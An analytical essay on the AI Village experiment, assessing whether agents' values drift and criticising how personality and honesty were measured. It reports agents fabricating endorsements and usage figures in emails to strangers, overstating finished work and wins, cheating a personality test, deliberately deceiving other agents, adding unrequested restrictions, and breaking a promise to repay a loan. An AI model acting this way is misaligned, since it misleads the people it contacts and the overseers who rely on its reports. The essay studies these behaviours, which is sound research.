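3. In emails to other charities, Sonnet 4.5 wrote that Heifer found the tool "valuable". It told GiveDirectly that Heifer had tested the tool's loading speed, which o3 had done, and at one point it credited the testing to Heifer's Senior Director.
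4. Haiku 4.5 wrote that Heifer had fully adopted the tool and that one or two other charities were about to start using it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also wrote that Heifer had adopted it, and added that Heifer had praised its potential for addiction recovery programmes.
5. Opus 4.1 at first combined the refusal it had received with Sonnet 4.5's "social proof". Some tens of emails later, it was describing the tool as "Heifer International validated and deploying globally".

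The word "validated" probably caused much of the exaggeration. It could mean that Heifer had looked at the tool, approved it or used it, and an agent that had not seen the reply to Sonnet 4.5 could easily choose the strongest meaning. The whole process took about three days at most. AI Digest reports that the agents were already citing Heifer as social proof on 29 October, the day they found its refusal, and the goal ended on the 31st.

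Opus 4.1 is the most puzzling of the four because it had received a refusal itself. Tekofsky found both the refusal and Sonnet 4.5's claim in its memory file, with nothing to connect them. She suggests "doublethink", meaning that the agent held two contradictory beliefs without noticing. A more charitable reading of the first emails is that Heifer had sent two replies, and Opus 4.1 may have thought that one person had turned the tool down and another had liked it. That does not explain "deploying globally", for which Tekofsky found no basis in the file.

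The first error in the chain also persisted after the goal ended. AI Digest's summary includes the claim that Heifer "had at least reviewed the screener". Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had misread the refusal while working as an agent, also wrote the summary. It may have copied the claim from the chat transcript or drawn the same wrong conclusion again.

### The puzzle-game emails

When the agents began promoting their game, they had no misleading report from Sonnet 4.5 to build on. Three of the four Claudes were accurate at first, but Tekofsky observed that they began "splitting off from reality" after about five to ten emails. Sonnet 4.5 was inaccurate from the start. It told the gaming channel Wanderbots that it had followed the channel "for years", which was impossible because the model was released that September.

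Haiku 4.5 later claimed that "major healthcare organizations nationwide" had deployed the game. It had been emailing such organisations, so it may have mistaken the recipients for users. Opus 4.1 wrote that many teachers were already using the game as a warm-up in class. Claude 3.7 Sonnet invented quotations from users and figures for how much people played. Its reasoning before one of these emails was a note to include "User growth/traction metrics to demonstrate relevance".

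That note suggests the agent invented user numbers and praise because promotional emails normally include them and it had none. The inventions were plausible, much like the budgets and contacts o3 had made up. Kozobarich describes the same failure, in which agents with incomplete notes may invent a missing detail and then treat it as fact.

The figure of five to ten emails is only a rough observation. By the tenth email, an agent had also worked longer, rewritten its notes and waited for replies that didn't come, so the number of emails may not be what mattered.

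### Overstated results in earlier goals

The Claudes had been exaggerating to each other and to staff since the summer. During the merchandise contest, 3.7 Sonnet reported that it had sent promotional emails and set up pages on Instagram and Google. A fan wrote to point out that none of this had happened. In the benchmark goal that followed, 3.7 Sonnet announced a working controller for wheeled robots, although it had run no tests and had no robot to try it on.

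Claude Opus 4 rushed through the same benchmark goal, often doing only a small part of each task, such as writing the script for a podcast and counting the podcast as finished. Binksmith reports in *Claude Plays... Whatever it Wants* that Opus 4 claimed 95 completed tests, while Tekofsky later gave the figure as over 50. The two figures may refer to different dates, since AI Digest's summary, *Design the AI Village benchmark for open-ended goal pursuit*, reports that Opus 4 reached 50 five days before the end. That summary accepts the 50 without question and praises the agent's speed.

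In the games week of August 2025, Opus 4.1 claimed to have won at Mahjong Solitaire, in which the player clears a board by matching pairs of tiles, though it had not matched a single pair. Opus 4 declared victory at Minesweeper after misreading the screen. It thought it had flagged all ten mines when it had flagged four, and it read the counter of remaining mines as 000 when it showed 006. Binksmith counted no wins by any of the seven agents. But AI Digest's *Complete as many games as you can in a week!* (2025) names Opus 4.1 as the likely winner and credits it with completing games of Mahjong and 2048. To complete 2048, a player has to build a tile worth 2,048, and Opus 4.1's highest tile was 256.

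Some of this happened because the models of 2025 often misread screenshots. But misreading alone should have led the agents to underestimate their results about as often as they overestimated them. Binksmith had the impression that they imagined success much more often than failure. His impression fits the Claudes better than o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had underestimated their merchandise sales. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did not always exaggerate, and recognised during the games week that it was making no progress.

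### Seven emails each from GPT-5 and Gemini

GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro sent only seven outreach emails each. GPT-5 repeated the Heifer claim and invented endorsements for the game. Gemini's emails were all truthful. Tekofsky half-jokingly named it the "Most Honest Village Agent So Far", even though it had falsely reported bugs.

Gemini's seven emails are too few for this comparison. The four Claudes tried to send about 75 each on average, and most of them were still accurate at the start of the game campaign. If Gemini had gone wrong at the same rate, its seven emails could still all have been true. Gemini also sent so few emails at least as much because of technical trouble as because of restraint. During the poverty campaign its email program froze, and it spent days trying to get back into its account.

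GPT-5's emails are slightly more informative because its first seven included false claims. It could have taken the Heifer story from the chat, but it seems to have made up the endorsements of the game itself. So Anthropic's models were not the only ones to make false claims in outreach emails. o3 can't be compared because it sent no outreach emails.

### The search for intent

By November 2025 Sage had run 16 models, some for hundreds of hours, and had not noticed any agent state in its reasoning that it intended to lie and then do so. Tekofsky therefore avoided calling the emails lies. Staff then searched more systematically, and in February 2026 Tekofsky reported that they had reviewed 109,000 summaries of the agents' reasoning and found 64 cases in which an agent expressed an intention to fabricate something and then did. The agents had reported web addresses that did not exist or actions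 they had never taken.

This comes to about 0.06%, or one summary in 1,700. The 64 cases show that Village agents sometimes knowingly make things up, which the November post could not show. The rate does not mean that the agents were honest 99.94% of the time, because most reasoning in the Village is about where to click or what to open next, when an agent has nobody to lie to. If, for illustration, one summary in a hundred came just before a report to somebody, the 64 cases would make up about 6% of the occasions on which an agent could have lied.

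The count also misses false statements that an agent made without planning to. Tekofsky found no stated intention behind the Heifer emails, so dozens of false emails could have added nothing to the 64. An agent may also have had an intention that the summary of its reasoning left out. But the count may also include fabrications that weren't meant to deceive, such as a web address that an agent made up as a placeholder and meant to replace later.

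Tekofsky's review does not break down the 64 cases by month or model, so the total does not show whether any agent fabricated more over time.

### Why the claims grew

The agents clearly copied from one another, as they had with o3's imaginary mailing list. *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (2026) studies how such copying makes false claims persist, but it examines claims planted deliberately, whereas the Heifer story began with an agent's misreading. Copying explains how that misreading reached the other Claudes, but it does not explain the puzzle-game emails, in which the agents exaggerated in different ways without a shared false report.

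Each agent also repeated its own earlier claims. Once an agent had written "validated" in its notes or in an email, it could use the word again without rereading Heifer's reply. Agents are not very selective about what they write down. *The Best Lack All Conviction* recounts that Claude Opus 4.5 put a line of Yeats in its memory file under the heading "CRITICAL" because a stranger had hinted that it would soon be important. But copying would only repeat a claim, so something else must have made the agents exaggerate it.

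Pressure to succeed is a plausible cause. The agents had a deadline and almost no replies, and a stronger claim makes a more persuasive email. Sage does not reward the agents for success, but the companies that trained them may have rewarded confident reports of finished work. Still, in the chess tournament of December 2025, the Claudes were the only models that refused to let the chess program Stockfish play for them, according to Sage's *AI Village reacts to HuggingFace incident*. They seem to have been stricter about following the rules of a game than about checking whether their own statements were true.

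The best-supported explanation is that the Claudes already had this tendency when they arrived. Opus 4.1 claimed its Mahjong win in its first week in the Village. Haiku 4.5 joined on 22 October and was helping to inflate the Heifer story within about ten days. Coding agents elsewhere have a similar problem. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* looked for two kinds of misconduct in 8,600 real transcripts, and one of them was "overselling success".

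The order of the two campaigns is also evidence against drift. By the end of October all four Claudes were making false claims about Heifer. If they had come to care less about accuracy, their emails about the game should have contained false claims from the start, but three of them began accurately and made false claims again only later. Sonnet 4.5 was the exception, though its behaviour could just as well be a trait it had from the start. We also don't know how the agents would have responded to a correction, because neither Sage's post nor AI Digest's summary mentions anyone telling them at the time that Heifer had endorsed nothing.

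A later case comes closer to a change in values. In *When AIs Enable Each Other's Misperceptions*, the viewer floomf2653 reconstructs how Claude Opus 4.6 came to break a promise in August 2026. It had borrowed play money on the prediction market Manifold and, judging by its reasoning on 6 August, meant to pay it back. That afternoon somebody broke into its account. GLM-5.2, an agent assigned to look after the other agents' well-being, then described the messages about the loan as a coordinated pressure campaign. About half an hour later, Opus 4.6 changed the line "IGNORE ALL SPAM" in its memory file to "IGNORE ALL PRESSURE from loan campaign". The next day it refused to repay the loan even if somebody gave it the full amount.

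Here a description that spread through the chat seems to have changed how an agent weighed a promise, and the memory file preserved the change overnight. But Opus 4.6 also objected that paying would "directly contradict my goal", so its assigned task may have contributed as much as GLM-5.2 did. One night is also too short to show a lasting change.

### The rules on contacting people

Sage did not restrict the agents' emails until Christmas. On 22 December 2025, staff asked the agents to do random acts of kindness and to get confirmation that each one was appreciated. According to AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025), the agents had counted 157 acts by Christmas Day, mostly thank-you emails. They checked that each email was in the "Sent" folder, although staff had asked for confirmation that it was appreciated. They had also become better at finding real email addresses. Opus 4.5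 discovered that adding ".patch" to the URL of a code change on GitHub reveals the programmer's email address.

One of its emails went to Rob Pike, a co-creator of the programming language Go, who responded with a furious public post. Two other well-known programmers, Dan Abramov and Guido van Rossum, told the agents to stop. Willison argued that the real problem was that the agents could email strangers without human review, and that Sage was wrong to worry mainly about their mistakes. In a statement that Willison reproduces, Binksmith answered that staff had now told the agents not to send unsolicited emails and probably should have done so during the poverty goal. On 26 December, about half an hour after announcing the rule in the chat, he extended it to comments and proposed code changes on GitHub.

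Staff later replaced the ban with a tool for requesting approval. The agent names the recipient and submits its message, and staff approve it only if they expect it to be of substantial value to that person. Binksmith explains that agents often overestimated this value or did not consider it. The rule protects strangers from unwanted messages, true or false, but does not make the agents more accurate. Because staff screen the messages, a fall in false emails since 2025 would be poor evidence that newer models are more honest.

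By the summer of 2026, some agents had become more cautious than the rule required. Sage reports in *AI Village reacts to HuggingFace incident* that the GPT-5.6 models were adding restrictions of their own. One of them, Luna, had filled its memory file with rules against bothering or messaging anyone, although its goal was to contact other AI agents, which had never required approval under the rule.

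## How far the models' personalities differ, and how this was measured

Sage's staff often describe the agents by family, meaning all the models from one company. In September 2025 Tekofsky wrote on the AI Village blog that Anthropic's models were earnest and agreeable workhorses, OpenAI's were mildly confused spreadsheet enthusiasts, and Google's Gemini was an "ambitious tortured soul". If these traits came from training, much of the models' later conduct can be explained without drift. But most of the descriptions come from people watching the agents, and only a few from counts.

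### The families and their exceptions

The Claudes resemble one another most. Tekofsky said in her early 2026 interview that successive Opus and Sonnet models have much the same personality, apart from Haiku, which constantly urges itself to go faster. When she compared the two fundraisers, she found that Opus behaved roughly like Sonnet but produced a huge amount of text. The Claudes also praised themselves early on. Tekofsky called Opus 4 its own "number one hype man" while naming it the Village's most consistent top contributor.

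OpenAI's models have less in common. GPT-4o kept pausing itself, while GPT-4.1 had to be told to stop posting. Their reputation for spreadsheets comes mainly from o3 and GPT-5. Tekofsky finds GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 less distinctive than their predecessors, except that GPT-5.1 writes ethical rules for itself. She thinks this may come from that agent's memory. The best sign of a habit shared across the family is from January 2026, when staff asked the agents to elect a leader. According to *AI Village reacts to HuggingFace incident*, all the GPT agents ran an infrastructure team for the election instead.

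The Geminis are suspicious of their surroundings but respond differently. In *Why AI Systems Can't Help Developing Personalities* (Pillay, 2026), Tekofsky says that Gemini 2.5 Pro concludes it might as well give up, whereas Gemini 3 Pro tries to work out what to do.

In early 2026, models from the same family, Claude, differed in whether they would deceive other agents. The agents were building a video game together, and each day some of them had the secret job of slipping a reference to eggs into it. Tekofsky reports in *Can Agents Fool Each Other?* that only Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 managed to deceive the group, both on their second try. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to play the saboteur, and GPT-5.1 forgot to.

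Impressions also depend on which episode the observer has in mind. In 2025 Tekofsky praised Gemini 2.5 Pro for honesty in its outreach emails. In 2026 Sage wrote that Geminis "will casually make up data" and that it had not caught the Claudes cheating. Sage had earlier reported, however, that the Claudes invented endorsements. These judgements can all be true of different models and different kinds of dishonesty, but they can't be combined into a ranking.

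### Word counts from the chat

In September 2025, Tekofsky's *The AI Village in Numbers* made the first attempt to measure the differences by analysing the chat messages of 12 agents. The agents had run for between 2 and 286 hours. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and Claude Opus 4 had each run for more than 200 hours, and the other eight for 50 or less.

| Measure | How it works | Result | Main weakness |
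|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment (VADER) | Scores words from a list as positive or negative | All mostly neutral; GPT-4o and o1 most positive, Grok 4 least | Can count "error" as negative in a perfectly calm report |
| Emotion words (NRC) | Counts words linked to emotions such as trust or joy | Positive words most common, then anticipation and trust; almost no disgust | Ignores what a word means in its sentence |
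| Vocabulary range (type-token ratio) | Divides the number of different words by the total | o3 unusually varied | Falls as an agent says more |
| Sentence length | Averages the words per sentence | GPT-5 longest, Claude Opus 4 shortest | Changes with lists and contractions |
| Slang and filler words | Counts words on a list | o4-mini most, GPT-5 least | Reflects tone more than conduct |
| Chat volume | Counts words and messages per hour | o4-mini chattiest, then GPT-4.1 | Depends on response speed and scaffold |

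Chat volume is the least informative of these. Sage's server reaches each model through an API, a connection to the company that runs the model, and some models respond faster than others. A model that takes ten seconds per step gets twice as many turns in an hour as one that takes twenty seconds, so it can post twice as much without being any more talkative. Tekofsky attributes most of the difference in chattiness to API speed and the scaffold.

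Comparing vocabulary range requires correcting for text length. "The cat saw the dog" has four different words out of five, a ratio of 0.8. In a longer text, words like "the" repeat more often, which lowers the ratio, so an agent that ran for two hours will score higher than one that ran for 286. Tekofsky therefore plotted the ratio against each agent's total words. All the agents except o3 fell on a smooth curve, and o3 used more varied words than expected for its total word count. This is the most convincing result in the analysis, though o3's many file names and codes may have counted as extra vocabulary.

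Gemini 2.5 Pro's despair barely affected its overall negative sentiment score, which was only slightly higher than o3's and lower than Claude Opus 4.1's. Every agent scored below 6%. But Tekofsky also plotted Gemini's score over time, and it peaked around 15 July, at the end of the merchandise contest.

An average over months can easily hide such an episode. If 3% of Gemini's text was negative in twenty ordinary weeks and 9% in two bad ones, and it wrote the same amount every week, its average would be about 3.5%. The plea for help probably wasn't counted, because Gemini published it on an outside website and the analysis covered the chat. Tekofsky links the peak to both the plea and the contest, but Gemini had posted the plea on 9 July and received its pep talk the next day. If the dates are right, its language was most negative several days after staff had apparently cheered it up.

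A word count can also mislead if it ignores how much each group writes. The dataset card from AI Digest includes a short program showing that the Claudes have used "genuinely" 2.3 times as many times in total as all other agents combined. The Claudes may well have a habit of using the word, but the ratio would be the same if they had written 70% of all the words in the chat and used "genuinely" at the same rate as everyone else.

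### Three wins for OpenAI

Tekofsky noticed that OpenAI models led on three aspects of style: GPT-4o on positive sentiment, o3 on vocabulary and GPT-5 on formality. She calculated a 12.5% probability of this happening by chance. Six of the 12 agents came from OpenAI, so if every agent is equally likely to lead, an OpenAI model would lead on any one measure half the time and on all three 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 of the time.

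This calculation assumes that every agent is equally likely to win a measure, and that winning one measure makes winning another no more or less likely. The first assumption is doubtful. A few unusual messages can shift the average of an agent that has said little, so agents with short stays are more likely to end up at the extremes. The most positive agents, GPT-4o and o1, and the least positive, Grok 4, had all run for 50 hours or less.

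A further assumption is that the three measures were the only candidates, but Tekofsky also looked at emojis, contractions, slang and message length. If she had tried six independent measures and then picked out the ones OpenAI won, the chance of at least three wins would be 42 in 64, or about 66%. It would have seemed just as striking if Anthropic, which had four of the 12 agents, had won all three measures. With exactly three measures, the chance that some company would win them all is about 16%.

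Tekofsky rightly treats luck as a serious possibility. Even if luck played no part, the wins would not show that OpenAI's models share a style, because a different model won on each of the three measures.

### The personality-test week

On 22 September 2025 Binksmith asked the agents to spend a week taking personality tests. AI Digest's *Take a bunch of personality tests!*, a summary by Claude Sonnet 4.5, gives some of the results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 89% for conscientiousness and 84% for agreeableness, two of the Big Five traits psychologists commonly use to describe people. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.1 both came out as ENFJ, a Myers-Briggs type associated with warmth and organisation. Gemini 2.5 Pro came out as ENTJ, which has "thinking" where ENFJ has "feeling". GPT-5 scored in the 4th percentile for extraversion and the 99th for emotional stability.

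The Claudes' results match their reputation, but Tekofsky explained in her interview that they first decided what their personality was and then chose answers to fit, since they had learned in training which answers lead to which results. Opus 4.1 answered all 375 questions of one test and welcomed the result as confirmation of the earlier ones, but answers chosen to produce a personality type can't confirm it.

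o3 answered "Neutral" to everything. For one test it skipped the questions and pasted in the address of a results page ending in 181 threes, the code for neutral answers. AI Digest's summary praises o3's shortcuts as creative problem-solving, whereas Sage later wrote that o3 had cheated at a personality test. Tekofsky remembers the OpenAI models in general giving neutral answers, but GPT-5 could hardly have reached the 4th and 99th percentiles that way.

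Tekofsky thinks only Gemini 2.5 Pro took the tests properly, because it looked in its memory for evidence about itself. For example, it might reason that it was not always organised because it sometimes had bugs. According to Kozobarich and Horwitz, it also agreed that it often resented people who did a slack job. These answers describe one copy of Gemini after five months of misclicks and unreliable colleagues. A fresh copy with an empty memory file would have had no such evidence to consult, so even Gemini's more careful answers reveal little about the model in general.

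The tests may have influenced the agents. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote an analysis of every agent's results, and the agents then used the results to invent characters and assign chapters for a collaborative story. An agent that noted in its memory file that it was a warm and organised ENFJ may then have acted that way.

### Winning contests, with and without Stockfish

In her review of 2025, Tekofsky wrote that Claudes "led on nearly every goal". The contests only partly support this. Claude Opus 4 clearly won the merchandise contest, but two of the four sellers were Claudes, so a winner picked at random would have been a Claude half the time. Tekofsky also says Opus 4 won the August 2025 games week with the only "skillful" win, although Binksmith had counted no wins at all. Other companies' models won the debates (o3) and the December chess tournament (DeepSeek-V3.2).

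DeepSeek won with the help of the chess program Stockfish, and the only checkmates in the tournament came from agents that let Stockfish choose their moves. The final standings are therefore weak evidence of who was best at chess, but they separate the agents that were willing to use Stockfish this way from the Claudes, which refused. This refusal is better evidence about values than a win would have been, because the Claudes lost games as a result. However, the agents had organised the tournament themselves, and the stakes were low.

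Sage regards cheating as a GPT tendency, citing o3's personality test and a 2026 game of Wordle in which GPT-5.5 cheated. These are two incidents involving different models. A fair comparison between model families would require counting how often each had an opportunity to cheat and did not.

An agent's results in the Village also depend on what the other agents do. During the games week, agents announced which games they were beating, and others copied their choices and scored more than they would have alone. When Sage repeated the goal without agents sharing information through the chat, they stuck with whichever game they tried first. An agent's perseverance or flexibility in a contest may therefore depend a good deal on what its rivals posted.

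### Counts of who directs whom

AI Digest counted orders given and received per hour for the later agents as well as o3. Hourly counts allow a fairer comparison between new and long-running agents. *DeepSeek News Wire*, AI Digest's November 2026 profile, charts them for DeepSeek-V3.2. Sage reported in 2026 that DeepSeek-V3.2 was the "bossiest" agent and GPT-5.6 Sol the least bossy, and that seeking authority was not associated with being more capable or better aligned.

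DeepSeek's count may partly reflect its position. In January 2026 the agents elected it leader, some only because it was already ahead in the vote. The leader had the power to set the week's project, so giving orders that week was part of its role. Group size also makes the hourly rates of DeepSeek and o3 hard to compare, because o3 had only three other agents to direct for much of its stay, whereas DeepSeek eventually had 26.

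Directing other agents is also different from misleading them. Sage says DeepSeek has the highest detected rate of "duping" other agents, but some of its false reports look like carelessness. DeepSeek once announced that it had posted seven technical comments on outside projects, but Claude Opus 4.8 checked and found that none had appeared. AI Digest has since published *Persuasion in the AI Village*, a study of DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. It now also offers grants of $1,000 to $6,000 for further analysis of the Village's data.

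### Traits across 80 models

Research outside the Village provides a much stronger test of whether models have stable traits. In *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026) collected 345,667 records of agents at work on 21 benchmarks and analysed a sample of 27,803, covering 80 models and 50 scaffolds. They calculated up to 318 features from each record, such as how often an agent planned, what it tended to do next, and what kinds of words it used.

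They then had to separate the model from its circumstances. For each feature, they treated the value in a given run as a sum:

value = overall average + task effect + scaffold effect + model effect + remainder

Because many models worked on the same tasks and in the same scaffolds, the researchers could estimate the task and scaffold effects and subtract them. They kept a feature only if it passed three tests:

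- **Stability.** They split each model's runs on a task into two random halves. The averages of the halves had to agree closely, with a corrected correlation of at least 0.7.
- **Consistency.** Models that scored high on one task had to tend to score high on others, with an average correlation of at least 0.3.
- **Discrimination.** At least 10% of the remaining variation had to lie between models instead of between runs of the same model.

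Only 79 of the 318 features passed, and the 10% threshold is fairly low, since a feature could pass even if nine-tenths of the variation was between runs of one model. On this evidence, models do have traits, but a single run can be a poor guide to them.

The 79 features reduced to six broader traits, which the researchers call planful, deliberate, talkative, responsible, energetic and absolutist. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi K3 were the most planful and GPT-5.1 the least, while Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2 stood out as absolutist. These results only loosely match the behavior seen in the Village, where Claudes were hard-working, GPTs were distractible and Geminis made sweeping statements. One of the two most planful models, Kimi K3, is not a Claude, and none of the six traits corresponds to self-praise or a love of spreadsheets. Newer models were more planful and less energetic than older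 ones, so a family's character can change from one generation to the next.

The study also casts doubt on personality questionnaires. The six traits had an average correlation of only 0.11 with the models' self-reported Big Five scores, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Even extraversion and energy, which should be related, had a correlation of 0.07.

DeepSeek-V3.2 shows a similar gap in the Village. In an onboarding worksheet, it described itself as fascinated by consciousness and "not always the most practical". While working with outside agents, it awarded itself points for each relationship and kept counting after other agents objected. However, AI Digest dates the worksheet to 5 September, more than eight months after DeepSeek joined the main Village, so a fresh copy of the model probably filled it in.

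### One copy, one history

Drift and a stable trait can lead to the same behaviour. Suppose an agent is given a new goal in its sixth month and neglects it. Its values may have drifted since its first month, when it would have worked on that goal, or the model may have a stable trait that would have made it neglect the goal then too.

A trait may also appear only under certain conditions. Pillay explains that a language model can simulate many characters, and that a long or unusual conversation can move it away from the helpful assistant it plays by default. Suppose a hundred copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro each went through two weeks of failed clicks. If almost all of them came to suspect sabotage, each copy would have changed, but the tendency to change in this way would be a trait of the model. If only five did, what happened to those five in particular would matter much more.

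Observers of the Village can't tell these cases apart, because it normally runs one instance of each model. They see only the sum of the model's average tendency and whatever that copy's history has added. If Gemini's readiness to blame its tools were 8 on some scale, the average across copies of the model could be 7, with this copy's history adding 1, or the average could be 2, with history adding 6. With ten copies, their average would estimate the model's tendency, and the spread between them would show how much their histories mattered. Zhao and colleagues ran each model many times, but in separate benchmark runs rather than continuously for months, as in the Village.

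Sage has a little evidence from agents with fresh memories. In a side village, Tekofsky asked new copies of several models to open a Twitter account. The Claudes all declined, some on ethical grounds and others because of obstacles such as CAPTCHAs. GPT-5 kept trying, and o3 made up a username and password. She has noticed that fresh copies sometimes object to things that the long-running agents don't. This could mean that the Claudes' scruples weaken during their time in the Village, which would be close to value drift. But staff helped the agents in the main Village set up their accounts, so those agents never faced quite the same choice.

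The fine-tuned leader of May 2026 raised the same problem. The agents that designed it wanted little more than a tool for assigning tasks, and it pushed them to keep working for 20 hours with orders, often in capitals. Yet when staff asked separate instances of the same models what makes a good leader, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash argued against micromanagement. AI Village's *AIs finetune their own leader* suggests that dozens of hours in the Village may have given the agents simpler preferences, but concludes that one run isn't enough to tell. The separate instances had also only answered a question, while the Village's agents had a job to finish, and the others readily accepted GPT-5.5's first draft. New instances given the same job might therefore have built a similar leader.

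## How changes of model, goal and setup confound comparisons over time

Even if we knew a model's usual traits, we would find it hard to track one agent over time, because Sage kept changing the Village. Between April 2025 and July 2026, staff changed the models, the goals, the length of the working day, the agents' tools and the rules about who could talk to whom, often several in the same week. Each of these is a confound, meaning it changed at the same time as the agents' behaviour and could explain what looks like value drift.

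### What changed and when

The table draws mainly on AI Digest's timeline and its pages about later goals. It leaves out some goals and some of the models that joined in 2026. "Free choice" covers both the early holidays and the later weeks when staff asked the agents to pick their own goals.

| Starting | Models | Goal | Setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 April 2025 | GPT-4o, o1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet; by 24 April GPT-4.1, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro replace the first three | Fundraiser | 2 hours a day; viewers can write in the chat |
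| 12 May | | Free choice | |
| 16 May | o4-mini replaces GPT-4.1 (22 May); Claude Opus 4 replaces o4-mini (23 May) | Story and park event | |
| 19 June | | Free choice | |
| 26 June | | Merchandise contest | Chat closes to viewers partway through |
| 16 July | | Free choice | Chat reopens |
| 18 July | | Benchmark | 3 hours a day; chat closes for good by the end of August |
| 13 August | | Free choice | Tool for requesting human help (15 August) |
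| 18 August | Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Grok 4 join | Games | |
| 25 August | | Free choice | |
| 1 September | Claude Opus 4 leaves (8 September) | Debates, then human-subjects study | |
| 22 September | Claude Sonnet 4.5 joins (30 September) | Personality tests, then "therapy" | |
| 6 October | | Free choice, then personal websites | |
| 20 October | Claude Haiku 4.5 joins (22 October); Grok 4 leaves (29 October) | Poverty reduction | 4 hours a day from 22 October |
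| 3 November | GPT-5.1 joins (mid-November) | Puzzle game | |
| 17 November | Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro join during November; o3 leaves at the end | Substack | |
| December | DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.2 in the Village by the end of the month | Forecasts, free choice (8 December), chess, acts of kindness | Ban on unsolicited emails at Christmas |
| 5 January 2026 | | An elected agent sets the goal | |
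| 16 February | Claude Sonnet 4.6 joins and Claude 3.7 Sonnet leaves (18 February) | Free choice | |
| April | Claude Opus 4.7 and Kimi K2.6 join | Fundraiser in one room, free choice in the other | Separate rooms for stronger and weaker models; staff approve outreach |
| 27 April | GPT-5.5 joins | Interactive worlds | Staff reshuffle the rooms |
| 8 June | Claude Fable 5 joins (9 June) and is gone by 13 June | Public event in one room, surprises in the other | Speech tool; web hosting with databases |
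| July | | Goals for individual agents | 8 hours a day |

Some changes are missing from the table because Binksmith describes them without a date. By June 2026 Gemini agents had two extra reminders in their prompts, one to look up a button's coordinates before clicking it and one to take a single action at a time. The reminders address the misclicks that first led Gemini 2.5 Pro to distrust its computer. If the model complained less about bugs after getting the reminders, it might simply have been clicking more accurately.

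The prompt's reminder of the current goal did not exist in mid-2025 and may have been added around the turn of the year. AI Digest's *Elect a village leader. They choose this week’s goal!* reports confusion among the agents on 6 January 2026 because a "system banner" still showed the instruction to elect a leader, which they had done the day before. They avoided a second vote because GPT-5.1 decided that the leader's term was a week, not a day. If the banner was part of the prompt, a reminder that helps agents stay on task nearly led them to repeat a task they had finished.

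Tekofsky says the chat closed during the merchandise contest, and Binksmith says it closed in August 2025. Both are probably right, because it closed twice. Viewers were still helping with the stores on 30 June. Staff closed the chat some time after that and reopened it on 16 July, according to a message that AI Digest reproduces. The date of the second closing is uncertain. Tekofsky counts the benchmark goal, which began on 18 July, among the goals without viewers, but Binksmith's dates would allow viewers for at least its first two weeks.

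The longer working day changes what a month of experience means. When AI Digest's *Pick your own goal* (2026) announced Claude 3.7 Sonnet's retirement, the agent had run for 928 hours in about 46 weeks. An agent that works eight hours every weekday gets there in about 23. Weekly counts of misconduct also rise with the hours. An agent that makes three false claims per 100 hours will make about one every three weeks on the old two-hour schedule and more than one a week on the eight-hour schedule. (The FAQ on the AI Village blog gives eight hours in one answer and four in others, apparently because staff updated only the first. Kozobarich also gives eight.)

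The longest stretch in 2025 without a change of models was the 87 days from 23 May to 18 August, when the agents were Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. During that time o3 began neglecting shared goals and Gemini published its plea for help, so a change of models cannot explain either. But the agents also had three assigned goals and three holidays in those 87 days, and staff closed the chat, reopened it and lengthened the working day.

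### The early and late agents of 2025

Tekofsky compares three pairs of models to support her claim that agents stayed on task better in late 2025 than in early 2025. She says that GPT-5.2, unlike o3, had not abandoned its goals or invented a phone, and that Gemini 3 Pro, unlike Gemini 2.5 Pro, did not express distress. She also reports that Claude Opus 4.5 played 15 chess matches and made 18 exhibits for a digital museum, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet managed 8 of each.

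None of these pairs follows one agent through the year. Comparing the two Claudes is the fairest way to compare models, since both did the same tasks in the same weeks, but for that reason it can't show change over time. Tekofsky presents the contrast as a sign of how fast AI capabilities are advancing, and comparing older models with newer ones makes sense for that purpose. But it doesn't show that the agents of April had become more reliable by December.

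Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the spring agents, was still in the Village in December and had not obviously become more reliable. According to AI Digest's *Each agent* (2025), it and Gemini 3 Pro, one of the winter agents, began the free-choice week of 8 December by cataloguing supposed bugs with names like "The Toast Blockade". Binksmith told the agents that both Geminis were particularly prone to mistaking their own errors for faults. Gemini 2.5 Pro already had this habit in the spring.

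The newer models also had less time to fail. GPT-5.2 had been in the Village for less than three months when Tekofsky's review appeared, whereas o3 had stayed for more than seven. An agent with a 10% chance of a serious lapse each week would get through eight weeks without one 43% of the time, but through o3's 32 weeks only about 3% of the time. A clean record over a few weeks therefore doesn't rule out a fairly high rate of failure.

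Tekofsky makes a second such comparison when she writes that the agents' "self-models are evolving". In early 2025, agents sometimes thought they were human and planned to attend their own events. Later in the year, they more often assumed they were in training or under evaluation. Her example is Gemini 3 Pro, which called December 31 a day "in this simulation". That model had joined only in November, so its remark cannot show that an agent's view of itself had changed since the spring. The difference in what agents believe still matters for judging their values, because an agent that believes it is being tested may behave better than it otherwise would.

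### How an average can fall while the remaining agents get worse

Binksmith invites researchers to ask how the agents' cooperativeness varies over time. The obvious method, plotting the monthly average across all the agents, can mislead, as an invented example about false claims shows. Three agents, A, B and C, work for some months, and then staff replace C with D.

| False claims per 100 hours | Earlier | Later |
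|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 3 |
| B | 6 | 7 |
| C | 10 | (gone) |
| D | (not yet there) | 1 |
| Average | 6 | 3.67 |

The average falls by 2.33, which looks like a large improvement in honesty. But both of the agents that stayed got worse. We can split the fall into two parts:

- change within agents: (1 + 1) / 3 = +0.67
- replacement of C by D: (1 − 10) / 3 = −3

The replacement produced a composition effect more than four times as large as the change within the agents, and in the opposite direction. The average for A and B alone rises from 4 to 5, and this is the change relevant to value drift.

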